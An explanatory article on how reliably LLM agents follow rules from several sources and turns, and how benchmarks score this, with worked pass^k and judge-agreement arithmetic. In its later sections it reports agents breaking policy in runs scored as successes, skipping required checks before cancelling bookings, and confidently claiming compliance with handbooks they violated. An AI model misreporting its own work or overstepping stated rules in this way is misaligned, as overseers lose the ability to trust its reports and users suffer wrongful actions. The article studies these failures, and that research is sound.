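# How reliably LLM agents follow layered user rules in multi-turn tasks

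## What layered rules are and how agents receive them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop, in which it can call tools such as a file editor or an email client, read the results and act again, with or without further messages from a user. People who use agents give them rules. For example, a company may forbid certain actions, a software project may have conventions, and a user may want to approve anything before it is sent. A rule is one requirement that an observer can judge kept or broken. Research papers usually call this a "constraint". Rules are layered when several are in force together but come from different sources, arrive at different times or apply to different parts of the work.

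### The agent loop and the harness

The harness is the software that runs the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness takes the user's message, builds a prompt around it and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. A turn is one user message plus everything the agent does in response, which can include hundreds of tool calls. The agent's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

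De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for an agent harness. The harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, manage what enters and leaves the model's input, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. For example, Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. "Harness" also has older meanings in software and is used for the test suites that grade AI models.

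Every request Codex sends is self-contained and includes all earlier messages and tool results, so the prompt grows at each step. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including its own output. As the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older parts with something shorter, which is called compaction. Unless training has already built in the habit, a rule can therefore guide the model only if its text is in the prompt for the current call.

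Most of that text does not come from the person typing. Bolin writes that the first prompt of a Codex conversation begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions for the model in use. The prompt then describes the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach) and gives directions on when to ask permission. Next are any instructions from the developer's configuration file, any standing instructions from the user, and a note on the working folder. The user's request comes last. InfoQ's (2026) summary of the same article lists AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions, among the inputs.

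Claude Code also adds messages during a session, which Anthropic calls system reminders. They can contain the project's instruction file, a list of available skills, or a note that a file has changed on disk. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), each call to the model combined a base prompt with further instructions and reminders from the harness's planning and context-management components. When the researchers changed the set of tools, the instructions changed too. The same model with the same user rules can therefore receive quite different prompts in two products, so a rule-following score applies to the model and harness together.

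A harness can also enforce a rule in ordinary code, so that the rule does not depend on the model following it. Claude Code lets users write permission rules that block a given tool call, and hooks, which are handlers that run at fixed points, such as before a tool runs. This enforcement may not cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex applies to its own shell tool, but tools from outside providers need their own safeguards.

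### An email agent as a running example

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that reads their inbox and can draft, send and file email. Over one session, it receives these instructions:

1. The system prompt, which the company wrote, forbids sending email to anyone outside the company.
2. In the first message, the user asks the agent to suggest replies and other actions but to carry out none of them without approval.
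3. In the sixth message, the user adds that every email about the budget must open with a one-sentence summary.
4. In the tenth message, the user tells the agent to send the reminder for tomorrow's team meeting right away, without showing it first.

The company rule, the approval rule and the summary rule are standing rules, which hold for all later turns until someone with the authority to do so changes or withdraws them. The instruction about the reminder is an exception that suspends the approval rule for one email. The company rule still applies to that email, so if the meeting list includes an outside consultant, the agent should leave that address off and tell the user. The approval rule applies again from the eleventh message on.

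An agent can get this wrong by holding the reminder back for approval, which ignores the exception, or by also sending the next reply unasked, which treats permission for one email as permission for all of them. The prompt does little to prevent the second error, because the harness sends "send it right away" back to the model with the rest of the history, and nothing marks the instruction as used up.

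### Rules from different sources

An instruction surface is a place where a rule reaches the agent. (Anthropic's glossary instead uses "surface" for a place where a person can open Claude Code, such as a terminal or a desktop app.) In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) distinguish six instruction surfaces in a coding agent and list platform developers, tool authors, project maintainers and users among the people who write the instructions. Skills are reusable instruction files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. According to Anthropic's glossary, some skills ship with Claude Code, some come in plugins, and users can write their own.

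| Surface | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | Instructions that the platform inserts at the start of each run, which users usually cannot edit | The platform's developers |
| System prompt | The agent's role and general behaviour | The developer of the particular system |
| Tool description | What a tool does and how the agent should use it | The tool's author |
| Skill description | When to use a skill and which rules apply while using it | The platform's developers, a plugin's publisher or the user |
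| Project file | Conventions for one project, in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The project's maintainers |
| User instruction | The current request | The user |

Many rules could go on more than one surface. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a rule for naming branches in a code repository fits in a project file or a system prompt but not in a tool description. The email company could likewise put its ban on outside recipients in the system prompt, the description of the sending tool, or both.

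Huang and colleagues distinguish surfaces from the instruction hierarchy, the order of authority that decides which source should prevail when two conflict. OpenAI's interface labels every item in the prompt with a role, and priority decreases from system to developer to user to assistant. Surfaces don't always correspond to these roles. For example, Claude Code delivers the project file CLAUDE.md in the conversation after the system prompt, typically inside a user message, so a maintainer's convention and a user's passing request can reach the model under the same label. When there are several CLAUDE.md files, the harness joins them in order from broadest to most specific without letting any file override another, so the model receives both instructions if two files disagree.

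### Rules that arrive at different times

Users rarely state everything they want at the start. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*, list five patterns that demand instruction-following across turns:

- The first instruction is vague, and the model has to ask what the user means.
- The user adds detail or broadens the task.
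- The user adds a new rule, which the model must fit into work already under way.
- The user refines the original request, and the model must update its understanding.
- The user asks for a consistent tone, role or style throughout the conversation.

In the email example, the summary rule is a new rule. The approval rule resembles the request for consistency, though it governs actions, while Zhang and colleagues refer to tone, role and style. The one-time exception has no obvious place in their list, and neither does withdrawing a rule, as when the user says in the fifteenth message that budget emails no longer need a summary. Refinement is the closest category to withdrawal, but a refined request still applies in some form. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 simulated 50-turn conversations, new rules add to earlier ones or replace them.

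The harness affects how a changed rule appears to the model. If someone changes the sandbox or approval settings in the middle of a Codex conversation, the harness leaves the original permissions message in place and appends a new one in the same format. Bolin explains that this saves computation, because the server can reuse earlier work only when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A user's change of mind reaches the model in much the same form, as a later message that contradicts an earlier one, and the model has to work out which still holds.

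### Rules for different parts of the output

Some rules apply to only part of the agent's output. The summary rule in the email example applies only to the opening sentence of one kind of email. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) studies this layering in written output. In one example, a financial report must have three main sections. One of these, the Executive Summary, must contain two subsections, and one of those, Highlights, must be a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year on year). A checker that treats these rules as a flat list would pass the "YoY" rule if the term appeared anywhere in the report, even if there were no Executive Summary.

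This kind of nesting is common. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from open-source applications. Of the 606 that prescribed a structured format, 411 (67.8%) placed at least one format inside another, and 25 went three or more levels deep. On average, output requirements took up 46.4% of a template's text.

Mao and Chen arranged the rules for each task as a tree. Their checking program finds the part of the response that a rule governs and tests the rule on that part alone. A section passes only if everything inside it passes. They ran seven models on 600 prompts, 150 at each depth, and measured the all-rules pass rate, the share of prompts for which the response followed every rule. GPT-5.5 scored 86.7% when all rules applied to the whole response, 49.3% with one level of nesting and 35.3% with three. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.7%, 42.0% and 22.7% at the same depths. The other five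 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, scored 6% or less at the deepest level.

The prompts are synthetic, and each asks for a single response without tools. The results are therefore better evidence about the models used in agents than about agents doing real tasks.

A rule can apply to only part of an agent's work. Claude Code lets a project tie a file of rules to certain paths, so that the rules load only when the agent reads or edits a matching file. The model may therefore first receive such a rule in the middle of a task.

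### How the question arose

Research on agents and on instruction-following developed largely separately. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) sorts the objective measures of the time into task success, similarity to human behaviour, and efficiency. It names six challenges for the field, including hallucination (confident falsehoods), role-playing and sensitivity to prompt wording, but does not list following the user's rules among them.

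Instruction benchmarks did check rules, but in single responses. IFEval used rules that a short program could verify, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. FollowBench stacked rules into steps of rising difficulty, and ComplexBench joined them with logical relations, for example a rule that applies only if a condition holds. Figures from Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, show how small these tests were beside the instructions that real agents receive, which their own benchmark, AgentIF, collects:

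| Benchmark | Instructions | Average length in words | Average rules per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 36 | 1.5 |
| FollowBench | 820 | 253 | 3.0 |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 448 | 4.2 |
| AgentIF | 707 | 1,723 | 11.9 |

IFEval has since become much less useful for comparing models. Mao and Chen report that leading models score above 80% on it, including some small ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

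Researchers then turned to longer conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) observes that much early work on evaluating and improving models used isolated prompts, and that multi-turn conversations bring their own problems, such as accumulating errors and drift from the context. Zhang and colleagues found few datasets that explicitly captured their five patterns. Multi-IF, a test that did cover added rules, chained IFEval instructions across successive turns and required each response to satisfy everything the user had asked so far.

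Two papers combined these lines of work in 2025. In March, *SOPBench* (2025) identified a fundamental gap in knowledge of how reliably agents follow operational rules and procedures, and introduced 663 tasks to measure that reliability. Two months later, Qi and colleagues called models' ability to follow real agent instructions underexplored. They paired system prompts from 50 working agents with user queries, and even the best model they tested followed every rule in fewer than 30% of cases.

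Surveys of agent evaluation have given layered rules limited attention. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) cites an earlier survey that lists cost-efficiency, safety, robustness and scalability as the main gaps. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, still describe task completion as the predominant measure. They discuss rules mostly under safety and as a concern of businesses, whose approval procedures, data policies and legal duties an agent must respect throughout a task. They state that an agent that a traditional benchmark marks correct may still fail in use because it broke a policy during the task. For example, the email agent could clear an inbox perfectly but send every reply without approval.

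*AI Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related argument that permissions must hold across all of an agent's steps, not only in its final answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a severe shortage of benchmarks that score agents in that much detail. It sorts 44 agent benchmarks from February 2023 to February 2026 by whether they score single turns, intermediate milestones or only the whole trajectory. The collection excludes safety and trustworthiness benchmarks, which would include some tests of rule-following, so the shortage may be somewhat less acute for rules than for problem-solving.

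The survey closest to the topic of layered rules is *Always-On Agents*, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026). It covers agents that carry information from one session to the next, including permissions and policy constraints. For each stored item, the researchers examine, among other things, what gives it authority, where it applies and whether anyone can revise it. An agent needs to know much the same things about a rule. Across 435 works, they found more research on storing and retrieving such information than on governing it. Governing it includes revoking a permission once it has served its purpose, such as the one-time exception in the email example.

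Several benchmarks from 2026 each address one kind of layering. SEQUOR varies when rules arrive, IFHierBench varies which part of the output they govern, and Harness-IF covers the surfaces that deliver them. Huang and colleagues compare their benchmark with ten earlier ones, none of which represents more than two surfaces.

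## How rule-following is measured

Researchers use "reliably" in at least four ways when they describe how agents follow rules. It can mean, for example, that an agent breaks few rules or that it never breaks any. The same behaviour can score close to 100% in one sense and zero in another.

### Four readings of "reliable"

Suppose the email agent goes through the same ten-turn session four times, with three rules in force at every turn. That gives it 120 chances to follow or break a rule. Its only mistake is sending one reply without approval in the third run.

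| Reading | What the score counts | Score in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule kept | Occasions on which the agent kept the rule | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| All rules kept together | Turns with no broken rule | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| All rules kept at every turn | Runs with no broken rule | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| All rules kept on every repeat | Tasks with no broken rule in any run | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Which figure matters depends on how much harm one breach does. For a rule about tone, 99.2% is probably good enough. If the mistake had been an email to an outsider, the company would care more about the 75% and the zero.

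Harness-IF, the coding benchmark with six instruction surfaces, reports a per-rule pass rate, the share of individual rules the agent followed. Huang and colleagues exclude from this rate any rules that a task gave the agent no occasion to follow. When one missing file would make several rules fail at once, they count only the most severe failure.

The all-rules pass rate is stricter. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, define it as a product of yes/no checks. For a response r and m rules, each check v is 1 if the response keeps the rule and 0 if it does not:

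pass(r) = v₁(r) × v₂(r) × … × vₘ(r)

The all-rules pass rate is the share of tasks in which the agent follows every rule. It can fall well below the share of individual rules followed. In the part of ComplexIF that relies on LLM judges, 14 models followed 90.6% of individual rules on average, but their all-rules pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

ComplexIF scores only the last response in a conversation. The researchers fixed the earlier replies when they built the benchmark, so the model under test did not write them. Xu and colleagues also removed 462 checks that asked about a particular earlier turn or the whole conversation, because these could not be judged from the last response alone. A ComplexIF score therefore shows whether the model follows the rules in the last response, but not whether it would have followed them in earlier turns.

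*SEQUOR* scores every turn. A turn succeeds if the response follows all the rules in force at that point, and per-turn accuracy is the share of conversations that succeed at a given turn. This accuracy does not determine the share of conversations without any breach. With 95% accuracy at each of 50 turns, 95% of conversations could have no breach while the rest fail at every turn. If failures were instead independent across turns, only about 8% of conversations would have no breach (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

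### How τ-bench tests an agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score for repeated runs, together with a benchmark for customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks in a retail shop and 50 at an airline. Each task has four main parts:

- **A policy document.** The agent's system prompt explains the company's procedures and restrictions. For example, an agent may exchange an order only after delivery, and only once.
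- **A simulated customer.** GPT-4 plays a customer from a hidden instruction that gives an identity, a request and some preferences. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.
- **Tools.** The agent can look up or change orders and reservations in a database that it cannot see directly. The tools themselves enforce some rules, such as refusing a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Others depend on the agent, such as working out how many bags a passenger must pay for.
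- **A database check.** When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include 54.04 and 41.64. The wording of the conversation can vary.

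The score for a run is the product r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database is correct and r_output is 1 if the customer received all the necessary information. This scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks it rarely or never solved.

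An agent can fail a run without breaking a rule. The researchers read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and traced four to mistakes in the customer's instruction. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In 25%, it made a wrong decision about what the policy required or allowed, and in 19%, it completed only part of the request.

A pass also doesn't always show that the agent used the rules. When the researchers deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, presumably because common sense was enough for most of them. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline tasks are therefore the better test of rule-following, at least for that model.

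### Repeated runs and pass^k

The score for repeated runs is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. Pass@k, a common measure in code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can test several attempts and keep the best. A customer-service agent gets one attempt with each customer, so consistency matters more.

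If a single run of a task succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs all succeed with probability pᵏ. The tester does not know p, only that c of n runs succeeded. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. Any given choice of k runs has probability pᵏ of being all successes, so the share of choices that are all successes equals pᵏ on average. The estimate for one task is therefore

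C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and pass^k for the benchmark is the average of this over all tasks.

Take a task with three successes in four runs:

- pass^1 = C(3,1)/C(4,1) = 3/4 = 0.75
- pass^2 = C(3,2)/C(4,2) = 3/6 = 0.5
- pass^4 = C(3,4)/C(4,4) = 0/1 = 0

The last value is zero because pass^4 requires four successes and there were only three. Squaring 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2 instead of 0.5. That shortcut overestimates consistency on average, most of all when there are few runs.

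In the original tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

### Where GPT-5.4's failures fall

A newer result shows what pass^k adds to an average. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, propose a second model that checks an agent's actions against company policy. Their baseline is a plain GPT-5.4 agent without this checker. They ran it four times on each of 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its scores were:

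| pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.485 | 0.460 |

If every task had the same 64% chance of success, pass^4 would be about 0.64⁴ = 0.17. The observed value is 0.46, almost three times as high. The four scores are enough to work out how many tasks had each number of successes:

| Successes in four runs | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if all were equally hard |
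|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 7 | 0.8 |

The failures cluster in certain tasks. Of the 200 runs, 72 failed, and 55 of those failures came from the 16 tasks that the agent solved once or never. Few tasks have a success rate near the 64% average, so the average is a poor guide to how the agent will do on any particular request.

Kang and colleagues also split the tasks by what the agent should do. The baseline succeeded in all four runs on 18 of the 24 tasks that required refusing a request that broke the policy, but on only 5 of the 26 that required changing a booking and following the right procedure. An operator could use this breakdown to decide which requests should go to a human, but the average alone would not be enough.

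Some of the 23 tasks with four successes would probably fail with more runs, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still succeed four times in a row about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The researchers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero. This probably made repeated runs more alike than a higher setting would have.

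### Checks by program and by LLM judge

A program can check some rules exactly. In the email example, it could compare each recipient's address with the company's domain. Other rules can only be checked by reading the conversation. The approval rule, for example, depends on whether "looks fine" referred to this draft or another one. The summary rule needs both kinds of check, because a program can count the sentences in the opening but can't determine whether they summarise the email. When a check requires interpretation, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the evidence and decides whether the agent followed the rule.

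Checking programs give the same result every time, but they can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues dropped an existing benchmark's bullet-point check because it failed any response that used an asterisk for anything else, such as bold text. After they updated their checking programs to the latest version, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed.

The greater limitation of checking rules with programs is that they can check only some of them. Kang and colleagues split the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements. A program that saw only the agent's proposed tool call could check 14 of them. The other 29 depended on the conversation or on information that the agent should have looked up earlier. In Harness-IF, programs alone decide about 13% of verdicts, and the rest involve a judge.

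The reliability of the scores therefore depends largely on the reliability of the judges, which three benchmarks tested in different ways.

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues had three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, grade the same saved responses from 14 models. A model's all-rules score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 nearly always the strictest. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's own responses scored 82.0% when it was the judge and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 was. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges, where 1 means an identical order.

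The judges agreed less well on individual rules than the raw figures suggest. Any two gave the same verdict on about 93% to 95% of the rules that they judged. But about 90% of those rules passed under any judge, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was between 0.53 and 0.64, which is moderate. The errors probably average out over thousands of verdicts, which would explain why the ranking is stable even though single verdicts are unreliable.

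Harness-IF normally takes the majority of three votes from GPT-5.2 as its verdict. To test this judge, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge 200 of these verdicts. Both judges reached a clear verdict in 116 cases and agreed on 62.1% of those. Corrected for chance, agreement was low (κ = 0.163), which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Changing the judge moved individual agents' pass rates by as much as 40 percentage points, though each of those rates was based on few verdicts.

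This is a weak result for a benchmark that depends so heavily on its judge. An earlier comparison with human verdicts showed better agreement (69.0%, κ = 0.515, 919 verdicts), but it used five votes instead of three. Huang and colleagues call the judge the largest source of uncertainty in their measurement. They rely on patterns that hold across models, such as lower scores on rules that go against a model's habits, and treat differences between models ranked next to each other as unresolved.

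The Harness-IF judge has a harder task than the ComplexIF judges because it reads the record of a whole coding run, while they read a conversation and one response. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also suggests that long records are difficult to judge. On 200 human-labelled examples from coding agents, LLM judges agreed well with people on narrower questions, such as whether an agent had read certain files, but less well on instruction-following, which required them to track every action through long logs.

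A judge can still be accurate on long records. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as its judge, at a very high reasoning setting and running as an agent in Codex. The judge agreed with humans on 96% of 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8, with κ of about 0.90. The judge, the harness and the wording of the criteria all differ from those in Harness-IF, so the comparison does not show which of them made the difference, and every benchmark has to validate its own judge.

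**SEQUOR tested its judge on answers written to follow or break a given rule.** The researchers paired 500 rules with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to follow the rule and one meant to break it. The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers and caught 98.8% of the violations. Another candidate, GLM-4.7, accepted 91.1% of the compliant answers, but the researchers preferred GPT-OSS 120B for its efficiency.

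Both figures have a weakness. The researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand, so some "compliant" answers may have broken the rule, and the judge would have been right to reject them. Deliberate violations may also be easier to spot than those a model makes by accident in a long conversation. SEQUOR had already discarded rules on which several judges often disagreed. This makes judging easier but leaves out the vaguer requests that real users make.

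### How judge errors add up

An error rate that looks small for one rule can be large when several rules must all pass. Suppose a response keeps three rules, and SEQUOR's judge has an 88.3% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. The chance that the response passes is

0.883 × 0.883 × 0.883 ≈ 0.69

The judge would wrongly fail almost a third of responses that follow all three rules. It would rarely pass a response that breaks one rule and follows the other two, because it would have to miss the violation and accept both other rules, which has a probability of about 0.012 × 0.883² ≈ 0.01.

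The two errors do not cancel out. If an agent kept all three rules in 80% of its responses and broke exactly one in the rest, its measured score would be about 55%, assuming the judge's errors were independent. The true effect is probably smaller, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A response that is hard to judge on one rule may be hard to judge on all three. If the errors always coincided, 88.3% of perfect responses would still pass.

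Judge errors affect some comparisons more than others. An all-rules score can fall as the number of rules grows partly because the judge has more chances to reject a good response. Judge errors are less likely to explain a fall over the course of a conversation, since *SEQUOR* judges each turn separately. If the judge is equally strict at turn 1 and turn 50, its errors lower both scores but do not create a decline.

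### What the final result can hide

Even a perfect check of the final result can miss a broken rule, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge about τ-bench. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step still scores 1 if the customer did want the return, because the database ends up the same.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by agents including GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, and they call these runs corrupt successes. Their definition of a violation covers what the agent told the customer as well as the steps it took, so the figures include more than broken company rules.

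Kang and colleagues used a narrower measure, which was how often an agent changed a booking without first making a look-up that the policy required, for example by cancelling a reservation without reading its details. In tasks that called for a change, the GPT-5.4 baseline skipped a required look-up before 33.8% of its changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so before 14.7% of its changes and Gemini 2.5 Pro before 18.5%. Skipping the look-up is harmless if the reservation happens to qualify for cancellation, but otherwise it results in a wrongful cancellation.

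One problem with scoring the steps is that someone has to decide which steps the rules required. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks the whole run against them. AgentPex gave 85 out of 100 to one airline run with a perfect τ²-bench score, partly because the agent had not looked up the reservation again after cancelling it. The second lookup may be sensible, but it came from AgentPex's own prediction of a good plan, so an agent that omits it has not necessarily broken a rule it was given.

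Evaluators need to check an agent's steps rather than rely on its own account of them. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents working under long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that this confident language also misleads LLM judges about whether an agent completed its task. A judge therefore needs the record of tool calls as well as the closing message.

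## Satisfying many rules at once

If an agent follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it follows all 20 in about 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Several benchmarks show how closely real models match this calculation and whether each rule becomes harder to follow as more are added.

### How ComplexIF builds and filters its tasks

ComplexIF has two sets of tasks. In the first, every rule concerns the form of the text and a program can check it. In the second, the rules mostly concern content and manner, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, and most of them need an LLM judge. Xu and colleagues built the program-checked tasks with an automatic pipeline:

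1. An LLM took requests from three existing datasets and removed every requirement about the output, which left only a topic.
2. The pipeline drew one to three rules for each topic from 54 types in IFBench, an earlier benchmark.
3. An LLM playing the user planned a conversation of 4 to 10 turns. The first rule went into the opening request and any others into later turns, in ordinary wording. If the rewording lost a number or a quoted phrase, the pipeline discarded the task.
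4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant, and the simulated user adapted each message to the replies.
5. The same model then wrote up to eight final responses. The pipeline kept the task only if at least one of them followed every rule.

The researchers thinned out the most common rule types and the one-rule tasks, which left 1,245 tasks. For the judged set, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and rules modelled on examples from the AdvancedIF benchmark, and the pipeline applied the same eight-attempt filter. This produced 1,471 tasks with 1 to 20 rules each, 6.8 on average.

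In one program-checked task, a user wants a poem and sets two rules. An unquoted explanation must follow every quoted phrase, and each sentence must begin with the previous sentence's last word. The user gives the first rule in turn 1 and the second in turn 3, and repeats neither in the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

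The filter removes impossible tasks, so a failure is evidence about the model. But a task needs only one success in eight attempts to pass the filter, so it can still be very hard to get right the first time. The filter may also favour the model used to do the filtering. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every judged task at least once during construction, and it has the best score on that set.

### Results with one, two and three rules

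Xu and colleagues tested 14 models: three Claude models, two Gemini models, and nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. These are some of their all-rules pass rates:

| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | All program-checked tasks | Judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
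| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 64.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on program-checked rules, followed every rule in fewer than half of the tasks. With three rules, most models scored about a third of what they scored with one, whether their one-rule score was 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models scored about half. Varying the number of turns between four and ten made no detectable difference.

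The one-rule column shows that these rules are hard even alone. One rule asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The Claude and open-weight models failed it in all 369 attempts, while the two Gemini models succeeded in six of 62. Of the 1,168 tasks that nearly every model answered, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would follow three ordinary rules in an office. The judged set is probably a better guide, since models followed 90.6% of its individual rules, against 37.5% in the program-checked set.

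### Checking the compounding arithmetic

If a model follows each rule with probability q and its misses are independent, it follows all n rules with probability qⁿ. For the judged set, this gives

0.906^6.8 ≈ 0.51

All 14 models did better than this, with scores from 53.0% to 76.5% and an average of 64.5%. Some of the difference arises because the formula treats every task as having 6.8 rules, when short tasks gain more than long ones lose. Applying the formula to each size group separately removes most of this problem:

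| Rules in the task | Number of tasks | Per-rule pass rate | All-rules rate if misses were independent | Observed all-rules rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 215 | 87.1% | 73% | 75.7% |
| 4–6 | 526 | 91.7% | 64% | 71.7% |
| 7–9 | 470 | 92.5% | 54% | 64.5% |
| 10–14 | 236 | 88.6% | 25% | 42.1% |
| 15–20 | 24 | 84.2% | 6% | 28.3% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the predictions average 55%, still well below 64.5%. The remaining gap suggests that mistakes tend to fall in the same tasks. For example, if a model makes one mistake in each of 100 tasks, no task passes, but if the same 100 mistakes fall in only ten tasks, 90 tasks pass. The judge graded all of a task's judged rules in one call, so some of the bunching could come from the judge being strict or lenient with a whole response.

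Program-checked rules show the same pattern, and no judge is involved. The per-rule pass rate was 40.1% in two-rule tasks and 37.6% in three-rule tasks:

- Two rules: 0.401² ≈ 0.16, against an observed 20.5%
- Three rules: 0.376³ ≈ 0.05, against an observed 12.5%

Xu and colleagues made this comparison separately for each model. Every model did better than predicted, by an average of 3.0 points with two rules and 6.0 points with three. They attribute this to some tasks making every rule in them difficult to follow, which concentrates failures in those tasks.

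The formula is therefore useful as a warning, but it predicts success rates poorly and underestimates them more as the number of rules grows. With 15 to 20 rules, it predicts about a fifth of the success rate that the models achieved, although only 24 tasks had that many rules.

### Whether extra rules make each rule harder

Adding rules could lower the all-rules pass rate by giving the model more chances to miss one, or by making each rule harder to follow. ComplexIF supports only the first explanation. Its per-rule pass rate for program-checked rules stayed roughly flat, at 33.4%, 40.1% and 37.6% with one, two and three rules.

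The eight-attempt filter could be hiding a decline. It kept a three-rule task only if the generating model followed all three rules in one response, so it probably removed many combinations that contained a very hard rule or rules that interfered with each other.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested up to 12 rules without this kind of filter. Fifteen models wrote short texts under rules such as an exact number of paragraphs, a banned letter or a list of required words, and programs checked every rule. The test excluded combinations that contradicted each other, but no model had to solve a task before it could enter the benchmark. The average difficulty of the rules, measured by how often models followed each one alone, was about the same at every count. The average per-rule pass rate with k rules fell along a smooth curve:

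per-rule pass rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

This gives 72% with one rule, 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. In this test, adding rules did make each one harder to follow. The all-rules pass rate fell much faster, to 5.7% at eight rules. It dropped below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

As rules were added, pass rates fell about twice as fast, relative to where they started, for rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, as for rules about word choice. Models often came close to following the rules whose pass rates fell fastest, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. This suggests that they understood the rule but lost track of it while writing.

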